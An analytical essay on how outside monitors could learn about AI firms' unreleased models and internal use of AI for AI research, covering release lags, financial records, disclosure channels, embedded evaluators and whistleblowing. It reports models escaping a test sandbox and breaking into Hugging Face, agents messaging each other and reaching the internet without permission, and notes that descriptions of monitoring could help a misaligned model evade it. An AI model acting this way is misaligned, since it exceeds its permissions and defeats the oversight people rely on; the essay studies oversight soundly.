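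According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general sale and gave the model only to selected outside organizations that maintain important software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic held this capability back for six weeks if giving the model to partners counts as release, or for 15 weeks if only public sale counts. The 15 weeks ended when Claude Fable 5, a comparable model, went on sale. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

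In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. A monitor with an ordinary account would therefore have measured a lag of 15 weeks for programming, but would have found that the lag had not ended for hacking, the skill that had led Anthropic to withhold the model.

A government can also lengthen the lag. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic disabled it for every customer to comply with the US order against access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access returned around July 1, so a monitor that had not finished testing in those three days had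 to wait until about 18 weeks after Anthropic's staff first used a model of this class.

The April system card has more than 240 pages of information about Mythos Preview, a model outsiders could not buy. Anthropic noted that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company found that the model's gains were above the company's earlier trend and concluded that the extra gains did not come from AI speeding up its research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A monitor enforcing a limit on using AI to build AI would want to check that conclusion, but the evidence was inside the company, so outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it.

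### Unreleased models in November 2026

Seven months later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they were selling. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release these models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

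The sources described a debate, inside the two companies and among AI researchers, over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some people wanted to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

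The phrase "far more powerful" doesn't quantify the gap, and the sources were anonymous. People who want training to stop also have a reason to emphasize how strong the models are. But the replies that Axios quoted did not dispute that stronger models existed, and sources at two competing firms gave similar accounts. A monitor could reasonably conclude that both firms had a substantial hidden lead in November 2026, but could not tell how large it was.

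Other researchers had expected something like this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews on whether firms would release models capable of doing AI research. Only 20 people clearly addressed the question. Half of them expected firms to keep such models internal, and four expected public release. Some thought the answer would vary by company, and one described a middle course in which a firm trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach the cheaper models it sells. The firm saves money by serving smaller models and prevents rivals from querying the large one to copy it.

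If firms never released their best models, the release lag would have no end date. A monitor could only count the time since a model's first use, and would need some way other than its release to learn that it existed.

### Scientific results from unreleased models

Firms often provide that information themselves by publicizing what an unreleased model has done. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, the inputs at which it equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros behave as the conjecture predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

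Anthropic did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. A little over three months later, one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had released millions of lines of code that let a computer check it. Axios identified the model as an unreleased research version of Claude.

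OpenAI announced in September that an advanced model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mills also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

A monitor learns from these announcements that a stronger model probably exists and one thing it can do, but the monitor can't test the model. Anyone with a computer can check the Riemann proof, but the proof does not show how many attempts failed, how much Alpöge contributed or how well the model does at anything else. A monitor also can't tell whether the August research version was the one that helped prove the hypothesis in November, or whether Anthropic had meanwhile put the August version on sale as Fable 5.1. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the strongest unreleased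 models may be especially difficult to assess. Outside evaluators sometimes examine such models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes, but the participating firms could withhold non-public details from the published report.

When a firm announces that an unreleased model has solved a problem, a monitor can try the same problem on products already on sale. If the best product fails many times, the unreleased model probably has an ability that customers can't yet buy. When a later product succeeds, the time between the announcement and that success is a minimum lag for that ability. The monitor has to use problems whose solutions are not yet public, or products that finished training before the announcement, because otherwise a product may have learned the answer from the published proof.

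Accidents also reveal unreleased models. According to Axios, such models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A firm has little control over when an accident happens or who notices it, so a monitor has more reason to trust this evidence than the firm's own announcements.

### Calculating the hidden lead

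A monitor can turn a release lag into an estimate of capability with a simple formula:

hidden lead = release lag × rate of progress.

If a firm improves by 14 points a year, the recent trend on Epoch AI's index, and sells each model three months after first using it, its hidden lead is 14 × 3/12, or 3.5 points. If its internal progress is twice as fast, the lead doubles.

| Release lag | Hidden lead at 14 points a year | Hidden lead at 28 points a year |
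|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 21 points |

For scale, Epoch AI put the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. A three-month lag would hide a gain less than half that size, and a nine-month lag would hide a gain somewhat larger than that difference.

The faster rate in the table is plausible. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. That is 2 points a month, or 24 a year. At that rate, a three-month lag would hide 6 points and a nine-month lag would hide 18.

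The formula assumes that a firm's models improve steadily, but they improve in jumps. Just after a launch, the firm may have nothing better in use, or it may already be using the next model. Even with no lag, a firm can have an advantage over its customers. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), frontier companies often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions of models, designed to comply with any request.

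The estimate is least reliable when progress speeds up. Suppose a firm has a constant nine-month lag and its internal rate of progress doubles on January 1, from 14 to 28 points a year. Until the end of September, it launches models it was already using before January, so its products keep improving at the old pace. A monitor that judges the pace from products would put the hidden lead at 10.5 points for all nine months. The real lead would grow by more than a point a month and reach 21 points by October, when the first products reflecting the change would launch.

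A firm that holds finished models longer before releasing them can look like one that has slowed down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and safety work. If the launch then comes six weeks late, customers will see what they would have seen if Anthropic had trained the model on schedule and held it for six more weeks. Under a limit on the rate of progress, delaying the training would comply, while holding back the finished model could conceal a breach.

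### Whether firms would still announce under an agreement

The data in the table of release lags all come from a period when firms lost little by being open. Anthropic could publish the date its staff started using Mythos Preview because no agreement restricted that use. A firm that had broken an agreement would be giving evidence against itself by publishing such a date. So the main objection to all these methods is that firms would stop supplying evidence as soon as it could hurt them.

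The usual reply is that a firm can hide a forbidden model only by giving up most of the profit from it. AI Frontiers put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025, and a firm that cannot sell the model has to recover that money some other way. The firm would probably also lose many of its customers if it sold only nine-month-old models while its rivals sold new ones. In the essay that Lotz describes, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart."

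The reply holds for firms that depend on selling access to their newest model, as most do today. But a firm can make money from a model without putting it on general sale, and some already do.

A firm could recover its training costs without a public launch by selling privately to a few large customers. Bove reported that in late June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. If 100 organizations each paid $10 million, they would cover a $1 billion training cost. With that many customers, word would probably spread that the model existed, but a rival government could not count on being able to test it.

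A firm can also sell a service that the model performs. Anthropic lets only vetted people and organizations use Mythos 5.1 directly, but the same model powers Claude Security, which it offers to all Claude Enterprise customers. Claude Security scans a customer's software for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer can judge the repairs but cannot ask the model to do anything else. Anthropic announced which model it was using, but a firm with a forbidden model could leave that out. Axios reported that some people want companies to keep their strongest future models and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

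A firm could also earn money from a model's results without letting any outsider use the model. In June, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos 5 to design candidate drugs for 14 protein targets and had found strong candidates for nine of them. A firm could license drugs like these. A monitor that looked only at AI products would miss this income, though it might notice that an AI company had suddenly become very good at designing drugs.

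Finally, the firm can use the model for its own research, which brings in no money directly and leaves the fewest outside signs. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the firm does nine months' work in six and gains three months. Since the leading American firms are usually only a few months apart, that could be enough to take the lead. The firm could then sell a later model that complied with the agreement.

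How much a firm gains from using an unreleased model for its own research depends on how much the model speeds up that research, and the public evidence on this comes mostly from the firms. In June, Anthropic reported that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI, and that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1's effect on its research was in line with existing trends. If those assessments are right, the gain from internal research alone would have been modest in mid-2026, well below what a firm could earn from sales. That gain grows as models get better at research, so lost profits become a weaker reason to expect firms to release their models.

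Firms already withhold help with AI research from competitors. Fable 5 has safeguards that block requests for help with certain parts of frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may have weaker safeguards. Its staff can therefore use an ability that its customers can't, and a monitor testing Fable 5 would underestimate how much the model could help build its successor.

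### Rules that apply only on release

An agreement that regulates only the models firms release can make hidden models more common. A firm decides whether to sell a model by comparing what it would gain with what the sale would cost, and the agreement raises that cost without raising the cost of internal use.

In an invented example, a model costs $1 billion to train and is worth $2 billion to the firm's own research. Selling it would bring in another $3 billion but would give competitors help worth $1 billion to them, which the firm counts as a loss. With no rule on release, the firm trains the model, sells it and comes out $3 billion ahead. If a rule on release costs the firm $2.5 billion in delays and lost customers, selling would leave it $0.5 billion worse off than keeping the model for internal use. The firm still trains the model, because internal use is worth twice what training costs,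 but it doesn't sell it.

If internal use were worth only half a billion dollars, the same rule would stop the firm from training the model. A release rule therefore restrains development only when internal use is worth less than the model costs to train. Otherwise, it merely hides development. For most of the industry's history, internal use probably wasn't worth enough to cover that cost, so rules triggered by release made sense. As AI does more of the research, more models will be worth training for internal use alone.

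Some rules already apply at release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they publicly deploy a frontier model, although some of its provisions also cover internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that such rules may do harm by widening the gap between the models firms use and those everyone else can examine. It recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down as well, and says Anthropic's restriction of Mythos was probably a mistaken delay.

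The argument against early release is that it gives more people access to dangerous abilities. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because its skill at finding software weaknesses could have helped attackers. According to the essay, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but whether it does so in later years is much less certain. The dispute matters to monitors because they cannot test the model during a delay, even one made for safety.

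Negotiators could avoid the problem by making obligations begin with a model's first internal use. Amodei's November essay included a small voluntary version. After training any model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. A binding rule of this kind would remove the incentive to withhold a model from release, but the monitor would need evidence from inside the firm because a launch would no longer reveal whether the firm had complied.

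### Prospectuses, accounts and computing budgets

A firm's financial records can show that it is spending heavily on work that has not become a product. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Bove described OpenAI as competing with it to reach the stock market. In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks, and after listing it has to publish accounts every quarter. Executives who sign false accounts can go to prison, so a monitor can trust these figures more than a press release.

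The most useful entries are the cost of serving customers, spending on research and development, and long-term commitments to buy computing power. For example, a firm might spend $40 billion a year on computing and report that $15 billion of it went to serving customers. The other $25 billion would have gone to training, experiments and the firm's own use of its models. If that remainder doubled in a year while the firm launched fewer products, a monitor would have reason to ask how the firm was using the money. The firm might be preparing one very large model, holding back several finished ones or doing more safety research.

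A company's accounts will not show which it is. Companies can report research and development spending as a single total that combines salaries with computing, and they do not have to divide it between models they sold and models they kept. A breach that costs $1 billion would be hard to notice within a research budget of $25 billion. A firm may also use most of its computing for things other than the products it sells, as the reports about DeepSeek's chips suggested.

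A prospectus also has to warn investors about risks to the business, and a monitor may learn more from these warnings than from the numbers. A firm that planned to keep its best models internal would give up sales, which investors would want to know before buying shares. If executives had discussed such a plan and left it out of the prospectus, shareholders could sue once the plan became public. A listed firm would therefore find it harder than a private one to hold back models for years without telling anyone, though it could describe the plan too vaguely to reveal that a particular model existed.

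Accounts also arrive late. Large American companies have up to 40 days after the end of a quarter to publish their figures, so spending that began on January 1 might not appear until about May 10, combined with everything else from that quarter. A private company need not publish accounts, but its suppliers may be publicly traded. A cloud provider that reports a very large new contract can reveal that some customer, possibly unnamed, has bought far more computing power than any product on the market seems to need.

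## Learning how a firm uses its models internally

A firm's accounts may show that it spends billions on research, but not how much of that research AI systems do. Whether the firm complies with a limit on using AI to build AI depends on that share. If an agreement lets AI systems do at most half of the work on a new model, a firm that raises the share from 40% to 80% breaks the rule, and it can do so with a model it already sells. A monitor that had found and tested every model in the world would still miss the breach, because the firm has changed only how it works.

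The first visible effect of a breach may come months later, when the firm releases its next model sooner than its rivals expected. By then that model may be doing more of the research on its successor. To learn of the breach earlier, a monitor needs information from inside the firm.

### Why firms may keep their best models at home

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced AI systems would be used first inside the companies that built them, and that some might never be released. They reasoned that because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labor, a firm might gain more by using its systems to replace and multiply them than it earns from customers. The firm might also expect whoever first built human-level AI to win the whole market, and so want to keep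 competitors from using its best systems or even knowing about them.

Stix and colleagues feared that an AI system with hidden aims of its own might shape its successors without anyone noticing, or that a company might gather economic and political power that the public could not see. They acknowledged that they had little evidence about actual practice. One of their few examples was Voice Engine, a speech system that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and kept from the public until early 2024.

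They also read more than 20 American and European legal texts, enacted and proposed, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public release. Some existing rules might therefore apply to internal use, if regulators and courts choose the broader reading.

The definition matters just as much in a restraint agreement. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available "exclusively for the developing organization." By that definition, the firm that moved from 40% to 80% with a model already on sale would not have deployed anything internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* deliberately uses a different definition, which includes any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that train models, even if customers can use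 it too. Negotiators would need something like the second definition.

### What a firm could disclose

The same paper sorts the information a developer could give into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to those on sale, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the firm's internal computing goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
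- **Safety mitigations:** how the firm watches its models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** who may use the models, which uses the firm forbids, and how staff report problems.

Information about usage is the most directly relevant to a limit on AI-built AI. If a firm reported that human experts reviewed 90% of changes to its training system in January and 30% in June, a monitor would learn, without seeing any code, that people had given up much of their control. It would still not know who had written the changes. The share of computing that goes to internal models is also useful, because a firm that hands research to AI has to run its models a great deal. Information about safety mitigations and governance matters more for an agreement that sets conditions on internal use than for one that caps it.

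Firms will resist some of this, so the paper picks out four disclosures that it describes as valuable and little burden to them. These include the share of changes that humans review and a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones. They leave out the share of computing and the length of unsupervised work, both of which a monitor would want.

The paper recommends that firms report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of their models changes significantly. It concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but argues that firms have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record can embarrass them later. That may be true of today's safety reports, but firms would be much more tempted to mislead if a truthful report could prove a breach.

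### Where the information goes now

Firms already pass on some information about internal use, or have promised to let someone examine it, through five main channels.

| Channel | Who learns | How soon | What the recipient or the public may not get | Would a rival state see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | The public does not get the summaries of internal-use risk | No |
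| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on sale in the EU | Most details stay with the AI Office | No, unless the rival is the EU |
| US pre-release testing | US government testers | Before launch | The government and the firm decide what to publish | Published results only |
| White House accord | The firm's board and its outside auditor | No deadline | Everything, if the firm chooses | No |
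| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, then readers of their reports | Weeks to months | Whatever the firm redacts | Published parts only |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. With quarterly reports, the state might not learn of a change made on January 2 until the start of April. Developers must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to file confidential quarterly summaries.

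The subject of these summaries is a larger obstacle than their timing. They cover the risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths, and a firm could honestly judge that risk to be low even if AI did 80% of its research. California can share the reports with the federal government, but the law does not provide for sharing them with Beijing.

**The European Union.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a monitor needs, because it asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models." When the code came out in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. These American firms thus agreed to tell a foreign public authority something about how they use AI to build AI, in return for an easier way to comply with the law of a large market. But the EU is a friendly authority,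 and developers provide the description when they sell a model, so they may never describe a model they don't sell.

**Testing before release.** In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In November 2024 it published its first joint test with the British institute, which examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had gone on sale four weeks earlier. Companies have since given both governments' testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways to bypass these safeguards, which the firms then fixed.

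A test of this kind examines a finished model and reveals little about how the firm has been using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks can arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Pre-release tests also miss any model that a firm never means to release. The results go to the firm's own government, which has reasons to keep them from a rival, and the United States has classified the framework under which it now tests the strongest models.

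On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team tests whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

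The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It covers training, so its checks could apply to a model before any customer uses it. But the checks concern dangerous capabilities, alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and hacking, and a firm could satisfy all of them while AI did nearly all of its research. The firm also doesn't have to show the results to any outsider except its auditor.

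### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators come closest to having the access that a monitor of internal use would need. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

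Three weeks later METR published its first findings under the new terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a question that a limit on AI-built AI would also raise. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

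A firm's public report can omit how close it is to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. If an agreement had forbidden a doubling, readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was complying, although the private version left that uncertain.

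METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after the July date. A delay that long would be hard to accept in an agreement if AI research kept accelerating.

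The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Under older terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review of another part of the same risk report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that it had redacted nothing. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic wanted to remove far more from what the evaluators with deeper access wrote.

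OpenAI took a narrower approach. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced agreements with four organizations, each working on a set question. The organizations may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
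| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, ongoing | Risk, including how far AI speeds up research | The public, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models covertly resist oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | The public, in two reports after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | The public, on OpenAI's general terms |
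| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) both describe work on alignment. None of the four organizations at OpenAI is assigned to measure how much of the company's research is done by AI. A monitor could get excellent reports from all four and still not know whether OpenAI was complying with a limit on that amount.

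The terms also limit what evaluators may publish, according to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A monitor could treat repeated refusals on one subject as a reason to investigate it further.

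Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not met chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

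When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners have more power, because they work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few people, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

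METR's November reviews are some evidence against the charge that it lacks independence, since METR contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point and told readers how much was missing. The charge that it lacks authority is harder to answer. If Anthropic broke an agreement, it could end METR's access before METR reached the evidence. That would look suspicious, as it does when a state expels inspectors, but a firm could choose a quieter method, as a dispute over the scope of a pilot shows.

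### What comes out without the firm's consent

Staff who disagree with what their company is doing may tell someone. Many employees of frontier companies signed the July letter on pacing AI research, so breaching an agreement to pace it would probably upset some of the people involved. In November, anonymous sources told Axios about far stronger unreleased models, which shows that employees do talk to the press.

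SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect every employee, and telling a newspaper is riskier than telling the attorney general. Companies have also used contracts to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them.

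Whistleblowing is well suited to enforcing a limit on using AI to build AI, because researchers would know from their daily work that AI was doing most of the research, whereas a secret training run might involve far fewer people. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know what the company is doing, so the number of possible whistleblowers falls as the violation grows. Monitors also have trouble checking anonymous reports, and if they receive none, they can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody talked.

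Accidents can reveal information that no one meant to disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described the other as a more capable "pre-release" model, and a week later said it was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

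After the first statement, a monitor could reasonably have waited for the stronger model to go on sale and tested it then. The correction showed that no launch was planned, so without the accident outsiders might never have learned that the model existed.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company had begun reinforcement learning runs in May and June for several research models it did not intend to release publicly. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was testing it with weaker safeguards than its products have. None of this came from a quarterly summary, a pre-release test or an auditor.

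The earliest related event in OpenAI's timeline is from May 12, ten weeks before the company's public statement. Much of that delay occurred inside OpenAI. In late May, one internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20.

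A firm can report only what its managers understand. If OpenAI had summarized its internal use of its models at the end of June, even an honest summary could have left out the most important thing happening in its research systems. An agreement that relied on companies' own reports would therefore miss some violations that no executive had decided to commit, such as agents using far more computing power for research than anyone had authorized.

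Accidents are also more likely to expose some firms than others. This one came to light because it harmed another company, which noticed and spoke up. A careful violator would have fewer accidents, and if it kept its models off the internet, those accidents would harm nobody outside the firm. A monitor should therefore give very little weight to the absence of escapes.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have reasons other than cheating to stay silent. Anthropic says some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that attackers, or a misaligned model, could use a description of a firm's monitoring to get past it. News that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research could also push its competitors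 to do the same.

Sharing secrets with an evaluator gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May they probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses.

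The usual reply is to give different audiences different levels of detail. The disclosure paper proposes giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details over secure channels and giving the public broad summaries, with some information released publicly only after a short delay. Financial auditors already handle confidential records this way. Less material also has to leave the building when evaluators work on a company's premises with its equipment.

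This reply works fairly well between a firm and its own government. It works less well for a foreign state, which would have to take the word of evaluators the firm chose and trusts. Cotra (2026) raises a deeper problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict rests on judgment, which other experts can examine only if they see the evidence. Cotra doubts that it makes sense to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before such methods exist.

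Measuring how much AI speeds up research has the same problem. METR and Anthropic saw much the same evidence and still struggled to interpret it, while a skeptical reader in Beijing saw the conclusion without most of the evidence. The argument for secrecy is also strongest here, because a record of how a firm doubled the speed of its research would be the best proof of a breach but also close to a set of instructions for doing the same.

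### What a rival state would need

The current channels mostly inform a firm's own government, its directors, or domestic readers of public reports. A rival state can read those reports too, but they can omit what it most wants to know. For the rival to rely on these channels, negotiators would have to change several things, starting with what firms measure.

The two sides would need a shared definition of AI doing research and a few figures that every firm calculates the same way. Candidates include the share of changes to training systems that people review and the share of computing that internal models use for research. Both are easy to distort, since a person might approve a thousand changes in an hour and a firm could label research computing as something else. Several figures would be harder to falsify than one, especially if inspectors could compare them with records of what the machines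 ran.

The reports would also have to go to someone the rival trusts. Negotiators could create an inspectorate with staff from both countries and from others. International nuclear inspection offers a partial model, because the inspected state may object to particular inspectors but can't choose its own. American and Chinese firms would each fear that the other country's inspectors were spies. As a compromise, inspectors from a third country could see the details and report only whether a firm had stayed within the limit and how confident they were.

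The law should require firms to give them access, so that a firm could not withdraw or narrow it partway through. Redaction would also need rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that the equipment is unrelated to a violation. A similar rule would have required Anthropic to give METR's readers some substitute for the evidence it removed, such as a figure that a second team had checked.

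Coverage is the hardest part to arrange. The accord's signatories are all American companies, and the new evaluators work at two American firms. If the Chinese government opened its companies to inspection, it would want equal access to American ones, and Washington would want assurance that Chinese firms had shown inspectors all their research. An evaluator inside a company sees only the systems the company connects them to, and can't rule out a second laboratory run elsewhere by the same firm or by the state.

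Stix and colleagues suggested that governments could reward firms for openness about internal use with access to energy and help with security. American companies agreed to describe their internal use to EU regulators when access to a large market depended on it, which also suggests that incentives can work. Governments might use similar incentives to persuade firms to accept foreign inspectors, but only while the firms still wanted what was offered. A firm that had moved its best models entirely into its own research might care less about losing a market.

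## Judging when a government will make AI work secret

A monitor can learn from a firm's products, accounts and embedded evaluators only while the government lets the firm sell, publish and admit outsiders. A government that sees a model as a military asset can withdraw that permission within a day. Political scientists' theories about when states hide their capabilities give a monitor some idea of which AI work is likely to become secret.

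### When states hide a capability and when they show it

A state that reveals a secret capability gains influence, because rivals who know about it behave more cautiously. But the capability loses some military value, because those rivals can prepare. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, study how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example from the 1960s, when the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring informed Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability.

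Green and Long argue that the choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends on whether its owner could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a program called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It kept the program secret because it had nothing equivalent and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses the program exploited fairly easily. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air-defense radio because it had other ways to listen and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

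A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft were real but apparently planted false technical details. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach for peacetime competition, when governments want to impress allies as well as deter enemies. CSBA, a Washington defense think tank, adds that a well-chosen disclosure can push a rival into spending money on defenses.

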